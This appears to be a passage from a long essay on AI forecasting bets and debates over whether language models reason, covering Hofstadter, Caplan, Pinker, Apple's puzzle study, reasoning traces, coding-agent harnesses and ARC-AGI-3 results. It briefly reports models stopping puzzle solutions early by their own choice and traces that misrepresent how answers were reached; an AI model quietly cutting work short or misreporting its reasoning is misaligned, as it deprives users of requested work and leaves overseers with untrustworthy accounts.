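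The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in an email debate that year with Hofstadter, Marcus, Scott Alexander, Steven Pinker and Ernest Davis. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), he recalled that Hofstadter was among those more struck by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but was already more frightened than the other sceptics of what such systems would become.

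A year later, Hofstadter told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter* (2023) that some of his "most core beliefs" about the world were collapsing. He had always thought that computers could match human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. He said he changed his mind as programs beat the best players at chess and Go, translation kept improving, and models began to answer hard questions in ordinary language and even write poetry. In another passage, quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said that the accelerating progress had caught him off guard.

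Hofstadter's books explain the self as a kind of loop, in which a mind perceives and represents its own activity. He was surprised that deep thinking could come out of a language model, where signals pass through the network in only one direction. He was partly mistaken about how the models work. Signals do go one way while the network chooses a token, but that token then becomes part of the input for the next one, so the system does feed its output back to itself. A reader of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the post that made the interview widely known, pointed to a 2020 paper showing that a variant of the usual design is mathematically equivalent to a network with loops. Hofstadter's theory may therefore have survived better than he thought, though nobody has shown that such feedback amounts to a self.

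In July 2023, Hofstadter responded to a text in which GPT-4, writing in his name, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found it nothing like him. He still thought it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities about the world, as quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023). This is compatible with his concession, since a system can be intelligent and still be a poor authority.

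The change was also less sudden than it looked. Gwern, who compiled the excerpts in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, notes that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, when he told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified. Many people had cited his public criticism as an authority, so it would have been useful for them to know about his private doubts. His reversal is good evidence that the models had exceeded what a thoughtful sceptic expected, but weaker evidence of how they did it, because he was reacting to their general progress and ran no new experiment.

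### A D in January, an A in March

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, often bets on his opinions and had a long record of winning. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it earned a D. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thought AI would soon do better. Caplan bet him that no AI would be able to get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

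GPT-4 came out in March. Caplan gave it the same midterm, graded its answers himself, and gave it an A. He had published the exam along with his own answers two months earlier, so some readers suspected that GPT-4 had seen them in training. He then gave GPT-4 a new exam, and it got another A.

Caplan's bet covered five exams and allowed six years, but the outcome he had bet against began to happen within three months. Although one or two exams could not settle the bet, he wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf", and he said that he now expected to lose.

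Caplan's concession covers less than Hofstadter's. Caplan had only estimated how fast language models would improve at a task he knew well, and had no theory about what they lacked. An exam is also the kind of short, self-contained work that models do best. But he had chosen the task, written the questions and marked the answers, so he had no reason to think anyone had rigged the test against him.

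### A fox wearing lipstick

Image generators in 2022 could draw almost any single object but often mixed up who was doing what to whom. That May, Marcus complained that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut riding a horse but struggled to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability *compositionality*, which means working out a description's meaning from its parts and how they fit together.

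Alexander thought that bigger models would fix this. A reader who comments as Vitor doubted it, and they bet $100. In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022), Alexander listed five prompts:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
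- an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

A model could make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a model got every element right in at least one image for at least three of the five prompts.

Alexander announced after only three months that he had won. A reader had run the prompts on Imagen, Google's unreleased image generator, and Alexander judged that it had drawn three of them correctly. But Imagen's operators did not let it draw people, so the prompts asked for robots instead, and readers still disputed whether some of the images were correct. Alexander withdrew his claim.

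Besides objecting to the robots, Marcus wrote an essay that September arguing that Alexander had let a handful of pictures persuade him, and that a few successes don't show that a system reliably understands how the parts of a sentence relate. There was good evidence for this at the time. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) had asked people whether DALL-E 2's pictures of simple relations, such as one object on top of another, matched their descriptions. The judges thought only about 22% did.

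OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. It drew all five scenes correctly, Vitor agreed that he had lost, and Alexander announced the result in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

The result supports Alexander's forecast better than his explanation. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. According to OpenAI, the 2025 generator works differently and is part of the same model that writes ChatGPT's text. Greater size and the change of design probably both helped, and the bet doesn't show how much each contributed. The prompts had also been public for nearly three years. Marcus was right that five prompts are too few to establish a general ability, but they were enough to decide who had made the better prediction.

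### Pinker and what "smarter" means

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued with Alexander about the same question since the 2022 email debate. In his contribution, *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he considered whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," he wrote. He agreed with Marcus and Davis that huge amounts of training data could at best make up for the lack of a world model. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief. People soon used its successors for all three tasks, though some of the legal briefs cited cases that did not exist.

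Pinker added that even if the blunders disappeared, this would not show that human language works like a GPT, or that the models were approaching AGI, "whatever that is". He set these limits before the results came in, so he can fairly repeat them. But they also meant that he would have to concede little if his doubt turned out to be wrong.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money on the outcome. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He said formal debates reward clever put-downs, and asked whether bets shouldn't be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". He stood by his description of most AI doom scenarios as preposterous. He also admitted underestimating how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), a Chinese report that relays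 The Decoder's account of the letter.

Pinker's main theoretical objection is to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it is limited by what it knows, since much knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. In emails Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Pinker similarly objected to thinking of intelligence as a magical potion.

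Alexander answered that his argument didn't require anything so ambitious. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper arguing that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is clearly bigger than both a tall, thin person and a short, fat one, even if it may be unclear which of the two people is bigger.

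Alexander also cited evidence that abilities rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor of this kind explains about 80% of the variation in language models' benchmark scores.

Pinker had anticipated part of this in 2022, when he compared *g* to horsepower, which is a real measurement but doesn't explain how a car moves. Horsepower still helps predict which car will win a race, and Alexander's argument is a prediction. The single factor also has limits. Developers have trained each new model on more of almost everything, so it isn't surprising that most scores rose together, and benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work.

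Alexander's reply is weaker on Pinker's point about knowledge. A more intelligent chemist may choose better experiments but still has to run them. The models' progress partly fits this, since it has been fastest in mathematics and programming, which need no physical experiments.

Alexander's more personal charge is that Pinker thought further progress implausible at every stage. He says Pinker began doing so in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and in 2022 doubted that larger models would stop failing at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Later models answer both questions easily.

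The charge is largely fair but overstated. Pinker did not call progress implausible when he said "Perhaps, though I doubt it". The 2023 sentence that Alexander quotes, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", is about the speed of improvement and is consistent with a lot of improvement. Still, Pinker's doubts were wrong in the same direction each time, and someone who notices that about his own forecasts should adjust the next one.

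Pinker replied again in November in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the dispute, gives him a point for still "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir". Pinker has conceded that the models surprised him, but he still holds the theory that led him to expect less of them.

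### What made it easier to concede

Caplan and Vitor could admit defeat without changing their views of the mind, because each had agreed beforehand on what would count and the result was easy to recognise. Vitor could pay his $100 and still believe that image generators understand nothing. To concede, Pinker would have to give up an account of what intelligence is, which no single exam or picture contradicts. Alexander, the optimist, was also bound by fixed terms, and had to take back his claim of victory when the images did not match the prompts.

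A date and a stake don't always make a prediction easy to settle. In 2017 Pinker bet the astronomer Martin Rees that no act of bioterrorism or laboratory accident would cause a million casualties in an event beginning by the end of 2020. The outcome depends on whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute.

These are only a few well-known cases. People who accept bets may be readier than others to admit mistakes, and a sceptic who loses within months makes a better story than one who quietly wins. Hofstadter made the largest concession without an agreed test. The Marcus–Brundage wager will add another case after 2027.

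If Pinker wants to bet on a verifiable prediction, he could draw one from his own theory by naming a scientific question that he thinks no amount of intelligence can answer without a new experiment. Alexander could bet that a model will answer it from existing data. They would need to agree on a judge and run the experiment afterwards to find out who was right.

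## Does a correct answer show that a model reasons?

A bet can settle whether a model gets the right answer, but not how the model got it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the parrot paper), told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models clearly work better than ordinary language models. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the models even where answers are hard to check. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who debated Bender, finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do.

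Mitchell compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which seems to work although nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on. How a model reaches its answers matters most when someone wants to use it on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Its past successes are a good guide to how it will do there if it follows a general method, but not if it relies on features that the old problems happened to share.

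### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of this question came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that researchers can make harder without changing the basic rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There is one spare peg.
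- **Checker Jumping:** make red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks, as in Kambhampati's tests.

Most of the comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles and used fewer tokens, but reasoning helped on harder ones. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain puzzle size.

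Two other findings made this look like more than a lack of skill. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began writing shorter traces, although they were well below their length limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size.

### Counting the moves

Critics of the study objected that the models had to write out every move. To move *n* disks in Tower of Hanoi, you move the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three disks take 7, and *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1.

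| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed, at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Apple allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens, which was too few to write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, also cited a model that stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

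Lawsen had found a worse problem with River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, as well as the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. In their revised paper, they acknowledge the River Crossing mistake only indirectly, writing that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at six pairs. In their defense, most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

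They also had a good answer to the objection about output length, since the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the limit. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the failures come well before the limit and now says that the models choose to stop early. Stopping early may explain some incomplete answers, but it can't explain an illegal move at move 40.

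Shojaee and colleagues say that answering with a program is like a student in an integration exam objecting that software can solve the problems. They add that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. That is a good reason not to be impressed by the program, but Lawsen's result still helps to explain theirs. Models that can write the program already know the method. Their trouble was in carrying it out, so it isn't surprising that putting the method in the prompt made no difference.

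Both sides had to correct their evidence, and both kept their conclusions.

### Small mistakes and sudden failures

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

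Results on River Crossing were much better once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle takes 197 crossings but very little reasoning, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Five pairs with a boat for three was much harder, since very few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

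Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think that models fail so suddenly at Tower of Hanoi because small errors build up in the part of the network that decides which earlier tokens to use. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. Their Hanoi prompt included a simple rule for choosing the disk: write the move's number in binary and find the last 1. Move 6 is 110, whose last 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. The rule left the models little to work out, but their accuracy still collapsed on long sequences.

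Raju and Netrapalli's formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. If *q* is 2, it simplifies to:

*accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))*

Here *c* is the number of moves. With a made-up noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. Each extra disk in Apple's version of the puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves, so adding three disks would lower accuracy from 98% to 6%. A model that follows the same method throughout can therefore seem to reach a sudden limit.

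A good fit doesn't prove the explanation is right, and Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt forced the model to follow one procedure, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had used different procedures for numbers of different lengths. That would support Apple's complaint that the models reason inconsistently.

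Newer models also get further before they fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task models could carry out in one go. V3 couldn't manage four without writing a reasoning trace. R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so whatever limit Apple found was not fixed.

### Bubeck's claim about newer models

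Bubeck told Quanta that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article gives no figures for this, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published results from running Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's long plans in the comparison with conventional planners make his claim more plausible, but Gemini is another company's model.

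The nearest independent test used slightly older models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved harder puzzles than the older models did, but their accuracy also collapsed when the puzzles became hard enough. The results warrant some caution because the study lists sizes for commercial models whose developers don't publish them.

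Its main inference is also doubtful. Utsho and colleagues expected real reasoning to get worse gradually, so they took a sudden fall as a sign of pattern matching. But they also use LeCun's formula for compounding errors, with moves in place of tokens. By that formula, even a model that understood Tower of Hanoi perfectly and rarely slipped would fail abruptly as disks were added.

*MechReasoner* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 1,120 questions about how physical mechanisms behave. The model got 60.9% right, compared with 32.2% for o3. In all six types of task, it scored between 19.6 and 75 points lower on the most complex questions than on the simplest. Some of that drop may occur because complex questions have more parts to get right. In one type of task, GPT-5.5 judged 98.4% of the individual cases correctly but got only 79.7% of whole questions right. These results don't contradict Bubeck's narrow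 claim about Apple's puzzles, but they show that GPT-5.5 still has a lot of trouble with complex questions.

### Training on the wrong traces

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to read a model's trace to find out how the model reached its answer, even though the trace looks like a record of that process.

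Ordinary traces can run for pages and are hard to check, so the group trained networks to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of how a standard search program called A* solved it, and the path A* found. A* keeps one list of places it still has to explore and another of places it has finished exploring, so another program can check whether a trace in this format is valid.

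The networks often gave a correct path after an invalid trace, especially on mazes unlike the ones in training. The group then trained more networks on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the trace for a different maze. These networks found paths as well as the earlier ones, or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the answers but didn't necessarily make the traces more valid.

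Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean. The length of a trace was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. Networks trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long traces for an open space with no walls between start and finish, a problem A* can solve with almost no computation.

The maze networks had only hundreds of millions of parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2, and had never learned ordinary language. The group found something similar with pre-trained models from the open Llama and Qwen families. In a question-answering task, training on correct answers gave better results when the traces were wrong than when they were correct. The researchers who spoke to Quanta acknowledged, however, that findings about smaller, open models might not apply to the newest commercial ones.

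Quanta describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, that examined leading open reasoning models. It found that 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" had minimal causal effect on answers to maths questions, and that removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. But the other 40% to 70% of the steps did have some effect on the answers.

Outsiders can't easily repeat these experiments on the best commercial models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the raw reasoning traces. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the reasoning behind its geometry proof.

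The experiments show that a sensible-looking trace is weak evidence about how a model reached its answer, but they don't show that the models fail to reason. A network can take a step without writing it down, as Claude did when it got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. People also misreport why they did things. In the group's tests, people who couldn't check the answers themselves became more likely to accept wrong ones when they saw traces or summaries.

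### Right answers from the wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested models on visual analogy puzzles similar to Chollet's and asked them for the rule as well as the answer. The models gave some correct answers with rules based on what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'" rather than the idea behind the puzzle.

In an invented example, each demonstration keeps the largest shape and deletes the rest, and the largest shape always happens to be on the left. A model that keeps the leftmost shape will get the test right if the largest shape is on the left again, but it will fail if that shape is on the right.

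In the Santa Fe study, models given the puzzles as images also sometimes stated the right rule but gave the wrong answer. Scores can therefore underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. However, a stated rule is more text the model generated, and it may be no more reliable than a trace. A better check would be to change the puzzle so that the shortcut no longer works.

Games offer another check, because researchers can compare what a model writes with what it does next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect it needed to use, but went on to consider whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong instead of acting on what it had noticed. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory. A score alone would not distinguish these two failures.

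### The case for judging by results

If a model keeps solving new problems, it becomes less and less likely that it is using a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 80% of new problems and the problems are independent. Its chance of getting 20 in a row right is 0.8^20, or about 1%. On this view, repeated success is evidence of a general method even if nobody can describe the method. We usually judge people this way, since we can't inspect their thoughts either.

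The argument depends on how different the problems are. If the same coincidence explains every correct answer, a thousand correct answers are no better evidence than one. The argument also requires counting the failures. Quanta mentions work in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the same approach fails.

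Kambhampati has another explanation for models' success in mathematics and programming. He thinks a model can absorb enough examples of the steps in a solution to put together a plausible answer, which someone can then check. This could explain an occasional success among many attempts. It is less convincing when a model succeeds on most of its first attempts at problems unlike those in its training, because putting familiar steps together correctly in a new situation is a large part of reasoning.

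### An experiment that could separate the two views

Most of the existing tests use famous puzzles, make the puzzles longer and harder at the same time, or check only the answer. A better experiment would do the following:

1. Invent several families of puzzles after the model's training has ended, keep them private, and use a conventional program to confirm that every puzzle has a solution.
2. Vary the number of moves separately from the number of rules that interact, and keep every solution well within the model's output limit.
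3. Make a twin of each puzzle that needs the same method but removes a likely shortcut.
4. Give the model the method in half of the trials, and always ask it to write down the position after each move.

*LEAD* (2026) already uses part of the fourth step for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Its prompts give the model the best strategy and ask for the position after every move, so a researcher can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

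A model with a general method should do about equally well on the original puzzles and their altered twins. It would still fail on some long puzzles, but mostly because it lost track of the position. A model that relied on shortcuts should do much worse on the altered twins, even those that took only a few moves to solve. If putting the method in the prompt fixed this, the model could follow the method but hadn't found it by itself.

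People should take the same test with pencil and paper. Someone who wrote out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves might well make a mistake, and few would conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab got results similar to Apple's, wants AI to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Testing people would show how reliable AI has to be to match a careful person.

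## Is a model with tools and software around it still a language model?

Many of the AI systems that people use for work combine a language model with other software. A programming assistant, for example, can search files, run code and test the result, and ordinary software controls what it may do. Suppose a critic said in 2022 that language models would fail at some job, and an assistant like this now does it well. The critic was wrong if the model did the part that the critic thought it couldn't do, but the success supports the critic if the ordinary software did that part. Many verdicts on the critics therefore depend on what the model did and what the software did.

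### How a coding agent works

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven AI agents, most of them for programming. They define an agent as a model plus a harness, and every harness they studied has a loop at its centre. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that prints every date one day late:

1. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools.
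2. The model proposes an action, such as searching the project for the word "date".
3. The harness checks the action against its permission rules, runs the search and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model proposes a change to one line, and the harness makes it.
5. The model asks to run the program's tests. Two fail, and the harness returns the error messages.
6. The model proposes another change. The loop continues until the tests pass and the model stops asking for actions.

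Here the model finds the mistake and writes the fix, but the tests determine whether the fix is accepted. This is close to Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo proposal, in which a model suggests plans and outside programs check them.

Such checks can help a lot, especially with a weak model. Kambhampati co-authored a paper on *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks a model's work while the model is still writing. Small programs test whether the work so far breaks any rule. If it does, the system discards what the model wrote after that point and gives it feedback. After five failed corrections, it returns no answer. The system raised the completion rate of a small model, Qwen3-30B, from 32% to 87% on a set of telecoms support tasks. A more powerful language model wrote the checking programs from a policy document, so even the rules came partly from a neural network.

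### Marcus claims vindication

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that a routine update had included a file meant for internal debugging.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argued that the code proved Claude Code was neurosymbolic. He pointed to a 3,167-line section, mostly if-then rules with 486 branch points, and compared it to classical symbolic AI. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He called this a massive vindication and said that Anthropic had not publicly acknowledged the change.

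Marcus broadened the accusation in a November interview with the Spanish science communicator Gustavo Entrala. According to Infobae, he said that companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023, while letting the public believe they were only making the models bigger. He thought they kept quiet because of ego and because a simple story makes it easier to raise money.

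The charge of secrecy is weak. Infobae points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about designing harnesses, and that Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic". Marcus is right, though, that some executives still emphasise scale. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated his 2017 view that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the amount of training.

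It is harder to say whether the companies adopted Marcus's *proposal*. He wanted symbols to do some of the reasoning, and in some systems they do. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi. A system that combined a neural network for recognising patterns with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model. It solved a four-block version in 78% of attempts, while the neural models failed completely.

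Explicit rules also improve reliability. In 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to always answer in an exact format. The model did so 93% of the time with training alone and 100% of the time with an added rule that made any other format impossible, Infobae reports.

Much of Claude Code's harness serves a purpose other than reasoning. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, almost everything left is for safety, permissions and automatic checks on the code. If the deleted parts had been doing essential reasoning, the new models must have taken it over. Marcus had always said that neurosymbolic AI was only a first step, but the harness does little to vindicate him, since he dismisses such additions as patches and wants the field to start from scratch.

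### What the 98.4% measures

Infobae also reports an estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code's source is infrastructure around a simple loop, and credits it to a university study. That study, *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), credits the figure to an unnamed "community analysis", so it is unclear who classified the lines or how. Liu and colleagues also describe the core as a loop that calls the model, runs tools and repeats, with most of the code in the systems around it.

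Even an exact count could not measure how much of the ability comes from the harness, because the leaked code did not contain the model. The model's parameters, which hold what it has learned, are stored elsewhere. The other 1.6% of the code, about 8,000 lines, is therefore also part of the harness.

A small harness can also produce good results. Barbaste and colleagues describe Mini-SWE-Agent, whose harness has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, a command line. Its reported results on a standard test of fixing real software bugs are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The developers reported these results themselves, using different models at different times, so they don't show that the larger systems' extra code is useless. Much of that code exists to prevent damage, control costs and recover from crashes, which the test doesn't measure.

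To find out what a harness contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the model the same.

### Astra with and without its memory

ARC Prize did this with GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in this setup, the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

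The second setup keeps the reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

Four models have scores in both kinds of setup:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's test, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
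| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |

Astra's two scores are its best in each setup, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum reasoning setting, the memory features raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. ARC Prize also compared games that Astra solved both with and without the memory features, and found that the runs with memory were 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

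The Next Web credited the 99.9% to the harness. The best evidence for this is that Astra scored 96.7% with memory even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above Astra's best standard score. Memory therefore mattered more than the reasoning setting. But the memory features only gave Astra access to its own earlier work and a better record of the game, not the rules or a program for finding good moves. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features and scored much lower, though on a different set of games.

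The standard setup also makes it possible to compare different models using the same harness. The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November, according to Infobae, and that improvement must have come from the models. Brooks was therefore only partly right to credit better control rather than more training, since both can make a large difference.

Strands Agents, which makes harness software, says its harness had a larger effect, raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company was promoting its own product, so the claim needs an independent check. If it is correct, either Opus 5 was capable of much more than its official score suggested, or the harness handled much of the task itself.

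ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup more relevant to Marcus's argument, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The programs did part of the reasoning symbolically, as Marcus recommends, but a neural network had written them, for a game it had not seen before.

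### The unit distance proof

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a grid that gives slightly more. He conjectured that for any fixed number δ above zero, the maximum would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

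In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model replaced the numbers behind Erdős's grid with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. For some fixed δ, this gives at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI says that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, without a harness designed to search for proofs. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean had checked the results, he answered that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean." Alon, Bloom and colleagues, who checked the proof, write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

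Outsiders can check the proof but not this account of how the model found it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI did not release the original output. The published reasoning trace is a summary that two people rewrote with Codex, so readers can't tell from it whether the model used tools or how many false starts it made. OpenAI had also tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and readers can't tell from one success how often it failed.

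The mathematician Tim Gowers was relieved to learn that the result was a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't claim this had happened. He also wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works differently because it relies on Lean, a program that can reject a bad proof before anyone reads it. Marcus has a good case for calling such a system neurosymbolic, since a program made of explicit rules does an essential part of the mathematical work. But in these systems, the proofs themselves still come largely from the neural network.

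If OpenAI's account is accurate, its model worked without this help. Programs that check answers may well have been important in its training, as they are for reasoning models generally, but a model trained with such programs can still answer questions without them.

### Calling a program and having symbols built in

The main reply to Marcus is that a reasoning model is still a neural network that produces tokens, even if some of those tokens are instructions for other software, just as a person who uses a calculator still has the same kind of brain.

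In Marcus's 1997 experiment, a neural network turned 15 into 14. A program that copies numbers would not have helped, because the network would have had to pass it the number 15, which it couldn't do. A model that calls programs successfully therefore already has some of the ability to handle symbols that Marcus thought neural networks lacked.

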